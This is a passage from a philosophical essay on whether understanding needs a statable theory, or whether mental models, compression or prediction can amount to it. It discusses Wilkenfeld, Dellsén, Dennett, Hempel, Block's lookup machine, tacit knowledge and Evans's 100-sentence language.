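Kelp thinks the criterion is still too demanding, because it requires a theory. Galileo's reader has no theory of how acceleration relates to mass. At best she has a constraint that any such theory must satisfy, yet she understands something. De Regt can't easily reply that her understanding isn't scientific, because the example comes from the history of science. If a theory has to be a set of statements, the operator doesn't have one either. But the objection affects only the requirement of a theory. The criterion's other requirement, seeing roughly what follows without working it out, applies equally well to a mental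 model.

Daniel Wilkenfeld made that change in 2013 (he has since developed another account, in terms of compression). Kelp quotes his definition in full. In plainer words, it is true to say that a person understands a thing if and only if:

- she has a mental representation of it;
- she could modify this representation in small ways to produce another representation of the same thing;
- having the new representation would enable her to draw effective inferences about the thing, or to manipulate it effectively.

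The standard of effectiveness depends on the context of the claim. A primary school teacher may truly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee hiring a professor of geography would have to say that the same child does not. Wilkenfeld also counts any structure in the mind as a "mental representation" if it has content and the mind can transform it.

On this view, Galileo's reader counts as understanding. She pictures the tied weights falling, first as two objects and then as one, and sees the contradiction when she switches between the two pictures. The operator whose model has a separate part for the leak also counts, because he can change that part after the leak is repaired. With the single fused formula, he could vary only the starting level and the number of turns, which might be good enough for someone who just wanted the tank filled on ordinary days,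 but not for the plumber.

### Two objections from Kelp

Kelp argues that Wilkenfeld's definition is too broad. In Kelp's example, a woman makes up a story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. The story is very detailed, and she has the imagination to extend it to new questions and correct small errors in it. Yet it doesn't improve her understanding of how the elephant evolved. Kelp points out that if she were a biology professor, nobody would think she should include the story in her lectures.

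Wilkenfeld's obvious answer to this version is that inferences from a false story won't be effective. But Kelp also imagines that the story is, by coincidence, entirely accurate, and he maintains that inventing it still did not advance her understanding. Grimm likewise denies understanding to a man who reads animal entrails and once, by a one-in-a-million chance, picks out a real cause. Jonathan Kvanvig had held in 2003 that such luck doesn't prevent understanding as long as the person's picture is accurate and coherent. Grimm sides with Pritchard against him and concludes that the picture must be reliably connected to the world. Wilkenfeld could add this condition without requiring anyone to state the generalisations. The operator already satisfies it, because he formed his model by turning the tap and watching what the water did.

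The other objection is to the idea that understanding requires an ability to manipulate representations. Kelp describes a being that knows everything but cannot draw inferences or make predictions. It has no need to, because it already knows what the results would be. He says such a being would surely understand everything.

This example is less convincing than the elephant story. Kelp does not think that knowing everything is sufficient for understanding. He describes a man who learns four facts about a strip of litmus paper from four people, each speaking a different language: that the sample turned the paper red, that acids and only acids do this, that the sample is an acid, and that the paper turned red because of it. The man is fluent in all four languages but hasn't yet put the facts together, so he understands very little about the litmus paper despite knowing a great deal about it.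 Kelp therefore requires that a person hold some beliefs on the basis of others, in a way that reflects how the facts support and explain one another. It is hard to see how a being with no capacity for inference could do this. Even if it could, anyone who knows less than everything will meet questions they can answer only by working something out.

On Kelp's account, the ideal is to know everything about a phenomenon in this well-connected way, and people understand it better the closer they come to that ideal. They count as understanding it in a given context if they know enough to succeed at whatever task matters there, assuming they had the necessary skills. Kelp includes the assumption about skills to deal with Wilkenfeld's case of a dyslexic student who understands the material but can't show it in the usual ways. The same assumption would let the operator count as understanding the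 tank if he lacks skill with words rather than knowledge about the tank. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti propose a different ideal with five conditions, including accuracy and intelligibility. They argue that transparency is not a reasonable condition even on the highest kind of understanding.

### Models of what depends on what

Wilkenfeld leaves open what a representation must represent. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation* (2020), answers that it must capture dependence relations, in which one thing fixes or changes another. Causation is the most familiar example, but Xanthippe's becoming a widow also depends on Socrates's death, and that relation is arguably not causal. According to Dellsén, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations in which it stands, and the more accurate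 and comprehensive the model, the better they understand. Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict. A scientist who assumes a frictionless surface may give up some accuracy for a more comprehensive model, and can understand the phenomenon better as a result.

A model of this kind also includes information about what does *not* depend on what. Someone who knows that the colour of the tank makes no difference to the level has a more comprehensive model than someone who has never considered it. Dellsén uses this feature to argue that people can improve their understanding of a phenomenon without explaining it. He counts even de Regt among those who deny this, because a 2017 version of de Regt's account requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory.

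Dellsén's argument rests on three kinds of case. In the first, no explanation exists. Physicists can measure the constant that gives the strength of electromagnetic forces, about 1/137, but no accepted theory explains its value. Suppose nothing does. A physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than one who was still looking for the reason, though she would have explained nothing. Kvanvig had earlier used the example of an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right. Khalifa replied that the chances do explain its path, because an explanation only has to cite something without which the chances would have been different. Dellsén changes the example to answer this reply. The electron now goes through one of two processes, each of which gives it an equal chance of going left or right. He argues that finding out which process it went through improves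 one's understanding of the event. But the discovery doesn't explain why the electron went left, because the chance of that was one half either way.

In the second kind of case, a model of one thing explains another. Ernest Rutherford had pictured electrons circling the nucleus of an atom without specifying where they could be. Niels Bohr allowed them only certain orbits, each with its own energy. An electron that jumps from one orbit to another gains or loses a fixed amount of energy, which is why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Dellsén says that Bohr explained the light but only posited the orbits, yet textbooks credit him with helping people to understand the atom. This is the least persuasive of the three kinds of case, because it is atoms that give off the light, so someone who thinks understanding requires explanation can say that Bohr did explain a feature of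 atoms.

The last kind involves discovering that two things are unconnected. The sun and the moon look almost exactly the same size from the Earth because the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and also about 400 times as far away. Generations of astronomers suspected that something linked the two sizes, but nothing does, and learning this improves our understanding of the sky. Dellsén reads the tied weights in the same way. Lipton thought that they help because they show that acceleration *must* be independent of mass, but Dellsén thinks it is enough that acceleration *is* independent of mass.

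Höhl, among others, is unpersuaded. In *Scientific Understanding* (2024), she examines the supposed cases of understanding without explanation and concludes that in science the two are inseparable. Dellsén's claim covers only objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole system, and he agrees that understanding *why* something happened requires an explanation. On his view, the operator can understand the tank by having a good model of it. Whether the operator also understands why the level fell from 6 to 5 depends on whether he can have an explanation without words, as Khalifa's argument about Dan and Fred suggests he can.

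Grimm doesn't accept such a sharp division. To understand why a cup spilled in a coffee shop, an onlooker has to pick out the knee that nudged the table, much as Grimm's cook picks out the onions. To understand the United States House of Representatives, someone needs to know how bills, amendments, committees and leaders depend on one another. Grimm thinks both cases require a map of dependence relations, and that the second map is only much bigger.

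He also explains why having a map isn't enough. A person might accept a correct diagram of the House on an expert's authority and understand nothing. Grimm's maps are "mobile", meaning that each item on them can take different values, and whoever understands the system can see how changing one value would change the others or leave them as they are. Dellsén is less specific. He uses "grasp" for whatever relation the mind has to its models, and doesn't say whether minds contain such models directly or represent them by sets of propositions. Grimm's requirement is more useful for deciding whether the operator understands, because it identifies something the operator must be able to do, which an onlooker could check and which distinguishes him from someone who only has a diagram of the tank.

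### Skill as a form of understanding

People learn much of what they know about systems through practice, and many philosophers put such knowledge in a separate category. Lipton called practical understanding "sui generis", and Kvanvig left it out of his account of why understanding is valuable. Bengson (2017) argues in *The Unity of Understanding* that this separation is a mistake. The baseball pitcher Phil Niekro understood the knuckleball, a pitch known for its erratic flutter, whether or not he could have explained it. Many carpenters sand wood with a stroke that cuts the fibres instead of breaking them, without knowing that this is what makes the surface smooth. A self-taught musician may know no music theory. Conversely, a physicist can understand the knuckleball without being able to throw, catch or hit one.

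Bengson rejects two ways of distinguishing the skilled performer from the theorist. The first is to say that only the theorist really understands. John Greco, who defines understanding as knowledge of dependence relations, accepts that a star gymnast who can't explain her backflip does not understand how it is done. Bengson finds this arbitrary because the gymnast's state, like the scientist's, is intelligent, orderly and robust, it comes in degrees, and people rightly admire it. The second is to say that "understanding" covers two unrelated things, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. But nobody has evidence for this like the evidence mineralogists have about jade. Treating the two as unrelated also makes it hard to see how they combine in a player-coach, whose grasp of the game is better than a player's or a theorist's alone.

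According to Bengson, both have a good *conception* of the thing they understand. A good conception is correct, covers the thing's central features, represents how those features are connected, and fits with the person's other conceptions. The person must also have mastered the concepts in it. Bitzer, the model pupil in Dickens's *Hard Times*, is another reciter. He defines a horse as a grass-eating quadruped with forty teeth, twenty-four of them grinders, but doesn't connect the grinders with the grass. A skilled user of a fretsaw, by contrast, adjusts her stroke when the wood is damp or the blade is dull, and can manage with a saw she has never held before. Bengson allows that her conception may be implicit, just as a four-year-old's conception of how to wiggle her ears may be no more than "like this".

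Bengson's examples support inarticulate understanding to different degrees. The carpenters don't know what their own stroke does to the fibres. Similarly, research has found that expert batters shift their gaze ahead of the ball to where it is about to be, without knowing that they do. Their ignorance of their own eye movements is no evidence that they misunderstand the ball's flight. Niekro is a harder case because, as Bengson notes, a pitcher who had never thrown anything but knuckleballs might not know that the flutter depends on the grip. If so, he would not know what would happen with a different grip, and on Dellsén's or Grimm's view he would understand the pitch rather poorly, however well he threw it. Bengson can reply that the pitcher understands *how to throw* it. That seems true, but understanding how to throw the pitch is different from understanding the pitch itself.

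The same distinction applies to the tank. An operator with the fused formula knows how to keep the level where he wants it, perhaps very skilfully, but his skill fails once the leak is repaired. If it extended to mended tanks, half-mended tanks and tanks with two leaks, as the fretsaw user's skill extends to damp wood and unfamiliar saws, he would have to be tracking the leak in some way, and would then have the kind of model that Dellsén describes.

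### Plans and what-if questions

We can't tell these operators apart by their forecasts of ordinary events, but we sometimes can by their plans. Suppose the leak has been mended, the level is 6, and the owner wants 9 by tomorrow. An operator with the two-part model knows that all 6 units will still be there, and gives the tap one and a half turns. An operator with the fused formula expects to lose 3 units overnight, gives the tap three turns, and ends up with 12. If the leak is only half mended and the tank loses a quarter of its water, the tap needs two and a quarter turns.

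The model also determines which plans an agent can think of. To hold the leaking tank at 8, the tap needs two turns, or 4 units of water, every day. Mending the leak would hold the level with no further water. An operator with the fused formula can compare tap settings indefinitely without finding this option, because nothing in his model stands for the leak. Grimm traces the special value of understanding to this kind of power. People who know how the parts of a system depend on one another can tell which part to change to get one outcome instead of another, so they can control events as well as predict them.

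But the record-keeper and Haavelmo's driver plan successfully without such a model. A plan is informative when it involves a change that the planner has not seen before, to a part of the system that a cruder model would leave out. The agent in effect answers a what-if question by acting on such a plan.

What-if questions also apply to systems that nobody can act on, such as the orbit of Mars. The owner of an almanac that lists the planet's past and future reversals can accurately predict the next one, but may not know why they occur. Someone who has played with an orrery may not know the date of the next reversal, but he can work out how Mars would appear from the sun. He can put his finger on the brass ball that represents the sun, turn the handle, and see that from there the planet never goes backwards.

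## The view that prediction is the measure of understanding

The almanac's owner can say when Mars will next reverse, and the man with the orrery can say that Mars would never appear to move backwards from the sun. The second claim is also a prediction, although it is about a place where nobody has stood. Perhaps the man with the orrery understands the planets better only because he can predict more about them. If understanding a system comes down to predicting it, the operator can understand his tank without being able to state the rule it follows.

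### What understanding is for

In *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, Walters (2025) asks what purpose understanding serves before asking what it is. She borrows this method from Edward Craig, who applied it to knowledge in 1990. She makes the modest assumptions that understanding is a success in thinking, concerns whole bodies of information, grows with expertise, and has an evolutionary history, and that complete understanding is conceivable.

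Walters then rules out the rival purposes. Understanding may be worth having for its own sake, but that doesn't explain why it evolved, just as the intrinsic interest of formal logic doesn't explain why people evolved the ability to reason. Michael Hannon has proposed that the purpose of understanding is to identify good explainers. But on the usual view, which Grimm defends, the purpose of explanations is to produce understanding, so Hannon's proposal leads in a circle. To avoid this, Walters turns to the skills that philosophers associate with understanding, such as Hills's six abilities. If those skills served only to produce more understanding, someone who already understood everything would have no use for them. Such a person would still need to make predictions, so Walters proposes that the skills are for prediction.

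The last step needs more support, since a person who understood everything would also still need to repair things and teach children. Prediction plausibly comes first, because repairing and teaching both depend on foreseeing what one's actions will do. But even if Walters is right that understanding serves prediction, which is all she claims, it doesn't follow that whatever serves prediction is understanding. Lungs are for supplying the body with oxygen, but an oxygen cylinder can do that without being a lung. The record-keeper's notebook could likewise supply predictions without amounting to understanding.

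Walters's evidence for the importance of prediction comes from *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. An animal that analysed each signal before choosing a response would always respond late. According to these theories, the brain instead compares its model's predictions with the input it receives and attends mainly to the errors. It must also decide how much to trust each error. If the operator expects a level of 5 and the gauge shows 4, either the hole has grown or the gauge is sticking, and he should revise his model only if the hole has grown. The theorists call this *precision-weighting*. Walters speculates that understanding is linked to it, and that understanding is the continual work of deciding which information to rely on in which circumstances.

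Other philosophers think that prediction and understanding can diverge. Angela Potochnik notes that some statistical models in ecology forecast well but are very hard to understand, while some simplified models are easy to understand but forecast less well. Walters discusses an old objection to predictive processing, which says that if the brain's only function were to avoid prediction errors, people would sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Someone in the room would predict perfectly and understand nothing, which seems to show that prediction and understanding are different goals. Walters replies that people expect the world to change, so nobody could believe that the darkness would last. She then imagines a room in which a person deals with the real world and every prediction comes true without effort. She sees no reason to deny that this person understands, but argues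 that the room is impossible, because people expect to be surprised now and then, and meeting that expectation would require some of their predictions to fail.

The argument may rule out an oracle that predicts everything, but an oracle that predicts only one water tank involves no contradiction. Someone who was told each evening what the tank's level would be the next day would predict the tank perfectly, but would predict other things no better than anyone else. It is hard to believe that he understands the tank. Walters also says that a model which predicts well but makes no sense to its users can still be understood, given enough time and effort. That is probably true of many models, but it implies that the users had the predictions before the understanding.

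### Predictions with consequences

The oracle's listener does no work to get his predictions and does not test them. Supporters of *active inference*, a version of predictive processing that gives a central role to action, would say that he lacks understanding for this reason. The essay *Prediction, Understanding, and the Discomfort Beneath the AI Debate* summarises a 2024 paper by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston as holding that prediction becomes understanding when it is "grounded in action, consequence, and stakes". An animal acts, its action changes what it senses next, and its survival depends on the result. The paper contrasts this with language models that learn mainly by predicting text from other text. Because the contrast concerns how a model is trained and used, a model that acts and learns from the results is closer to the animal. The essay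 goes further and describes even explanations as a special class of predictions, which people value because they help to coordinate later actions and beliefs.

Acting on a system helps people learn what depends on what. An operator who only watched the tank might notice that the level rises on days when the tap is open, but not know whether the tap raises the level or someone opens the tap whenever the level is about to rise. He can find out by turning the tap at times he chooses. But having something at stake doesn't guarantee understanding. The record-keeper will get her carpet wet if she misreads her notebook, and Haavelmo's driver may crash if he is wrong about the pedal. People can also understand a system without acting on it, as astronomers understand the orbit of Mars without having moved it. Action and its consequences are better regarded as an unusually good way to acquire and correct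 a model than as what turns prediction into understanding.

### Understanding as compression

A notebook would need 84 entries to cover every whole-number level from 0 to 20 with zero, one, two or three turns of the tap. The tank's formula produces all 84 from a single line. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that understanding consists in this kind of compression. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. She must store that representation, which Wilkenfeld calls a *kernel*, and have a mental process for unpacking it and some idea of which information is relevant.

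His main example is a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising a proof word for word. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been stuck. An experienced logician remembers the proof's strategy and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest, probably in different words each time. Right before the exam, a student who has crammed may recite more than the logician, but the logician can derive far more from what she has stored. The kernel doesn't have to be a sentence, so the operator's internal model would count if it were accurate and he could run it.

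Wilkenfeld measures compression by *minimum description length*, an idea from statistics. The length of a description is the length of the general hypothesis plus the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves out. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described as "alternate, starting with 0". If five digits break the pattern, the description must also list them. If a hypothesis is too crude, the list of exceptions is long, but a hypothesis that covers every exception becomes long itself.

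This explains why compression and prediction tend to go together. Measurements usually contain some random error, and someone who remembers a curve through every past measurement will carry those errors into his forecasts. If 22 scattered points roughly follow a simple curve, he will forecast better by remembering that curve, even though it misses most points slightly. But Wilkenfeld notes that a complicated curve through all the points may be shorter to store than the simple curve together with its 22 errors. He accepts that the complicated curve then gives more understanding for someone who wants to understand only those 22 points. The simple curve is better only for someone who wants to understand how the points fit into the wider world. How well a person understands therefore depends on which cases the kernel has to cover, as well as on how short it is.

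One might object that people often understand why a single thing happened without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is comparative. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same sentence, and so understands his lateness better. This reply leaves the daughter's own understanding largely unexplained, because she has learned a cause without compressing anything.

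Hubert and Malfatti imagine physicists who have a very accurate theory with 23 fundamental constants and later find another that makes exactly the same predictions with only 3. The second theory surely gives them a better understanding of the world because it is more compressed, although it does not let them predict anything new. Anyone who measures understanding by prediction therefore also has to consider how the agent arrives at the predictions.

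### Real patterns

Data can be compressed only if it contains some regularity. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses this fact to define what makes a pattern real. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form black squares on a white background, and then flips some of the dots at random. A list of the colours of all 900 dots describes the picture exactly. When few dots are flipped, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ..." is a much shorter description. As more dots are flipped, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than the full list. On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can produce it.

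The same data may contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett doesn't think that one of them must be wrong, because the choice between a simple pattern with many exceptions and a complicated one with few depends on how much errors cost and how much time there is to calculate. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for ordinary engineering.

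The definition makes success in betting a good test of whether someone has found a real pattern, but it doesn't explain why the pattern is there. Jones could get rich by betting on the alternating squares without knowing anything about the program that printed them.

### Explanation and prediction in Hempel

Hempel's model of explanation seems to offer a way to close this gap, because the argument that explains an event could also have predicted it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what a person knows first. Someone who knows that the tank stands at 5 explains this by looking for the rule and conditions that entail it, while someone who had the rule and conditions the evening before could have used them to predict the 5.

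The thesis makes two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Scriven objected with the case of paresis, a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. The syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, but nobody could have predicted it, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Hempel answered that the syphilis is then only part of an explanation. The second claim is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. This claim matters more here because it implies that good predictors can also explain. By 1965 Hempel himself had left it open.

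The barometer is the standard counterexample. When its reading drops sharply, a storm usually follows, so a sailor can use it to predict storms. But the drop doesn't explain the storm. A fall in air pressure causes both, so holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

The flagpole example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, separates prediction from explanation without leaving out the real cause. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's position and that light travels in straight lines, the pole's height and the shadow's length each entail the other, and surveyors can use either inference. Yet the height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse. Both inferences use the same short equation, so they can't be distinguished by compression either.

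Bas van Fraassen replied with a story in which someone builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will fall on a certain spot. In that story, he said, the shadow does explain the height. Wilkenfeld points out that the height is explained by the builder's intention, which came before the tower. But he thinks that effects can still contribute to *understanding* an event. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was, and knew only that his assassination started the First World War. From this he correctly worked out that the victim was important and that the assassins were foreigners. Knowing an effect can thus provide compact information about its cause, as a shadow does for a surveyor, but the example doesn't show that the war explains the assassination. Wilkenfeld is willing to grant that understanding *why* an event occurred may require knowing its causes, so his account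 is best read as one of objectual understanding.

### The Babylonian astronomers

Stephen Toulmin brought the same problem into the history of science in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers kept records of the sky for centuries and found arithmetical schemes for forecasting events such as eclipses, which tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. They could say when an eclipse was likely without any account of what the moon was or what darkened it. At about the same time, Greek philosophers in Ionia were speculating about what the heavenly bodies are and how they move, but could forecast very little. Anaxagoras, for example, explained lunar eclipses by the earth's shadow falling on the moon. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians were highly skilled forecasters but lacked understanding, and that forecasting is therefore not the central aim of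 science.

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) gives a comparable hypothetical example, in which astrology turns out to work for some people. The astrologers could tell us how their method works by handing over their books, but might still have no idea why it works. Unlike the astrology in this example, the Babylonians' method worked in reality.

A defender of prediction can't dismiss the Babylonians as mere keepers of lists, because their 223-month cycle is a short rule that compresses centuries of observations. On Wilkenfeld's account, they therefore had some understanding of eclipses. That seems fair, since they understood the rhythm of eclipses better than someone who thought they came at random. But there is much they could not have worked out from the cycle. The moon's path is slightly tilted, so at most full moons the moon passes above or below the earth's shadow. They could not have worked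 out that without the tilt there would be an eclipse at every full moon, or that someone standing on the moon during a lunar eclipse would see the earth cover the sun. These are predictions too, and Anaxagoras's idea, with a little geometry, gives both. So what the Babylonians lacked can be described as further predictions, provided that "prediction" covers conditions nobody has observed.

### A machine with every answer on file

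Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that holds a sensible hour-long conversation using only stored replies. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, most of them nonsense. Block supposes that a large team of programmers records every conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

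For an hour, the machine answers everything as sensibly as a person would, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play is not his own. Block is writing about intelligence, not understanding, but his argument applies to understanding too, since the machine is in effect a complete version of the record-keeper's notebook.

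A longer conversation would defeat the machine, but Block notes that the programmers could record conversations of any fixed length. He adds that a creature whose vision was made of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph, could receive only a finite number of different views in a finite time. In principle, programmers could therefore build a robot with a stored response to every situation it could meet in its lifetime. No test within that lifetime would put the robot in a situation its builders had not listed. A requirement to predict under new conditions therefore doesn't exclude it, though the size of the list does count against it.

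### Pegs and Martians

Hilary Putnam's peg example describes the opposite case, an agent that calculates everything and stores almost nothing. A rigid cube 15/16 of an inch wide fits through a square hole 1 inch wide but not through a round hole 1 inch across, because the face of the cube measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Someone with enough computing power could instead calculate the path of every particle in the peg and the board, for every way of pushing the peg, and predict that it would never get through the round hole. Putnam denied that this would be a good explanation. The calculation includes many details that make no difference, and it would have to be redone for a peg made of steel instead of wood, while the geometrical explanation covers all rigid pegs.

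Putnam and Jerry Fodor used such cases to argue that physics can't explain everything that the higher-level sciences explain. Sober criticises that argument in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. But the peg example is a problem for the prediction view even if Sober is right. Suppose the particle calculation does explain why this peg got stuck. The person who did it could still fail to notice that only size and shape mattered, and her predictions would be just as accurate.

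Dennett makes the same point about people, using an example he developed from an objection by Robert Nozick. Martians of vastly superior intelligence watch the stock exchange and see only particles. They can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the tape that records share prices. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But Dennett says they miss something objective if they don't see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He compares them to someone who doesn't realise that various devices could serve as the spark plug in an engine, and so hasn't understood what an engine is.

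An ordinary person can make some of the same predictions as the Martians from very little information. Suppose a listener overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who predicts the same thing has to calculate every turn and near-collision along the way. The listener's prediction would also still hold if the route changed, because the husband wants to get home and would find another road. The listener predicts by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*.

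*Real Patterns* gives a version of the argument that needs no superhuman physics. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the grid without error. Some arrangement of cells, probably about 10 trillion of them, would work as a computer that could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict every cell without ever finding out that the computer was playing chess. Another, who knew how the cells represented the pieces, could predict the next configuration by looking for White's best move.

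Dennett admits that the comparison has a flaw. A Martian who competes with a human at predicting must take his rival to have beliefs and to want to win, so it is strange that he never thinks of Mrs Gardner in the same way. But the comparison still works if the Martians have these concepts and leave them out of their predictions, which would be just as accurate. If accuracy were the measure of understanding, nobody could understand people better than these Martians do.

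One could accept that conclusion and say that the Martians understand human bodies perfectly but have never taken an interest in human beings. This has some appeal, but it gives up the claim that prediction is the measure of understanding. If that claim were true, an interest in human beings could add nothing to what the Martians understand.

### Compact predictions and changed conditions

The view therefore needs a further condition. The examples suggest two: the agent's predictions come from something compact, and they stay correct when parts of the system change. The table applies both conditions to the agents in the examples.

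| Agent | Predicts correctly in ordinary conditions | Predicts from something compact | Predicts correctly when a part changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor who knows only the barometer | Usually | Yes | No: expects no storm if the needle is held still |
| Babylonian astronomer | Mostly | Yes | No: cannot say what a different orbit would do |
| Operator with the fused formula | Yes | Yes | No: still expects 5 after the repair |
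| Block's machine | Yes | No | Yes, if the answer is on file |
| Dennett's Martian | Yes | No: calculates particle by particle | Yes |
| Operator with the two-part model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compactness alone is too weak a measure. On nights when the tank leaks as usual, the fused formula is shorter than the two-part model and gives the same answers, so compactness would rank the wrong operator higher. The ranking changes if the description must also cover mended and half-mended tanks. The shortest way to cover them all is one formula with an adjustable number that represents the leak, as the share of water that escapes. This formula also gives answers for repairs nobody has tried. For example, if a patch closes two thirds of the hole, the tank loses a sixth of its water, and level 6 with one turn becomes 7. An agent that compresses a wide enough range of conditions is therefore likely to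 end up with a separate part for each thing that varies independently.

Predicting correctly under changed conditions is the more demanding requirement, but what it requires depends on which changes count. Ten turns of the tap and an eclipse a century from now are new cases, but they don't change the system. The barometer and flagpole examples involve intervening on one part of the system and predicting what happens to another. Holding the barometer's needle still does not affect the storm, and shining a lamp on the flagpole's shadow does not affect the pole, but cutting the pole in half shortens the shadow. An agent that predicts all these results gets the direction of dependence right, which neither Hempel's model nor a short equation guarantees.

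A prediction view with both conditions leads to nearly the same verdicts as the view that understanding is a working mental model of what depends on what. Some differences remain. Wilkenfeld's compression account allows a person to understand by luck, if her kernel happens to be accurate, while Grimm requires a reliable connection with the world. Dellsén counts the discovery that nothing links the apparent sizes of the sun and moon as an advance in understanding, though it may not improve any forecast. On both views, however, the operator with the two-part model understands his tank without having to describe it.

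If prediction is the measure of understanding, correct answers should be enough, whereas the mental-model view treats them as evidence of what is inside the agent. Block's machine can be made to give the same answers as a person however long the questioning lasts, and the two differ in how they produce those answers. Anyone who excludes the machine by requiring compactness has therefore begun to judge agents by what is inside them, as the mental-model view does.

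## Can someone know a rule without being able to state it?

It is hardest to establish what is going on inside an agent when the agent cannot report it. If someone says that the operator has the generalisation about his tank but can't put it into words, the operator cannot confirm this. The claim may describe a real condition, different both from being able to state a rule and from merely getting the answers right, or it may just be a flattering way of saying that he gets the answers right.

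### Cyclists and speakers

*Tacit knowledge* is information that guides what someone does although they cannot state it. The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, uses his own cycling as an example. He may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. But he can't know how to cycle without knowing how to coordinate the movements involved, so he concludes that he knows how to make these movements too, although he can't say what they are.

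Polanyi explains this by where a skilled person's attention goes. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and he misses if he looks at the bat. People likewise rely on features they could not list to recognise a face or a mood. In experiments that Polanyi cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were always followed immediately by an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Polanyi identifies tacit knowing with understanding, provided that understanding includes the practical kind found in skills.

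Polanyi's examples show that people can have an ability without the words for it, but it is less clear whether they also have a generalisation. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, he gave a rule that keeps a cyclist upright. It says that for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve she must steer is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve a quarter as sharp. Cyclists do steer roughly like this. But physics can correctly describe how a cyclist rounds a corner without her knowing the equations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out, just as it can describe how a stone falls.

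The linguist Noam Chomsky used language as a stronger example, because speakers constantly deal with sentences that are new to them. English speakers understand at once that John does the pleasing in "John is eager to please" and that somebody else does in "John is easy to please". Few could state the rule they are applying. Chomsky held that they still know the grammar of their language, even though linguists describe it in terms most speakers have never heard. The rules can be very complicated, and one standard work on the history of English syntax has 156 pages on the subjunctive alone.

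### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that Chomsky's claim was about anything. He imagined two Danish schools. Boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and boys at the other from a streamlined modern grammar. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Each grammar *fits* what every boy says, but *guides* only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

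Quine accepted that speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, since nobody could learn infinitely many sentences one by one. He questioned whether speakers also unconsciously follow one grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Speakers accept ABC either way, and asking them which division is right doesn't help, because linguists have yet to explain what the question means.

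The same problem arises for the tank, where the two-line model and the fused formula give the same results for every ordinary night. Quine left room for an answer, but he asked for evidence of what speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting the same sentences. He suggested that they might be willing to make some inferences and not others.

### A language with 100 sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a language small enough to show what such evidence could look like. It has ten names, such as "John" and "Harry", and ten predicates, such as "is happy" and "is sad". Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One speaker has learned them as 100 separate items. Another has 21 principles: ten for whom the names stand for, ten for what the predicates mean, and one for how to combine a name with a predicate. Both speakers understand all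 100 sentences, but neither can explain how.

Evans proposed that tacitly knowing a theory consists in having a separate disposition for each of its basic principles. His account excludes the phrasebook speaker, even though she takes "John" to be about John in all ten sentences where it occurs. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on whether people understand pictures the way they understand sentences, explains that he required "full-blooded" dispositions, which means that a single state inside the speaker must help cause all ten judgements about John. The phrasebook speaker has a separate state for each judgement.

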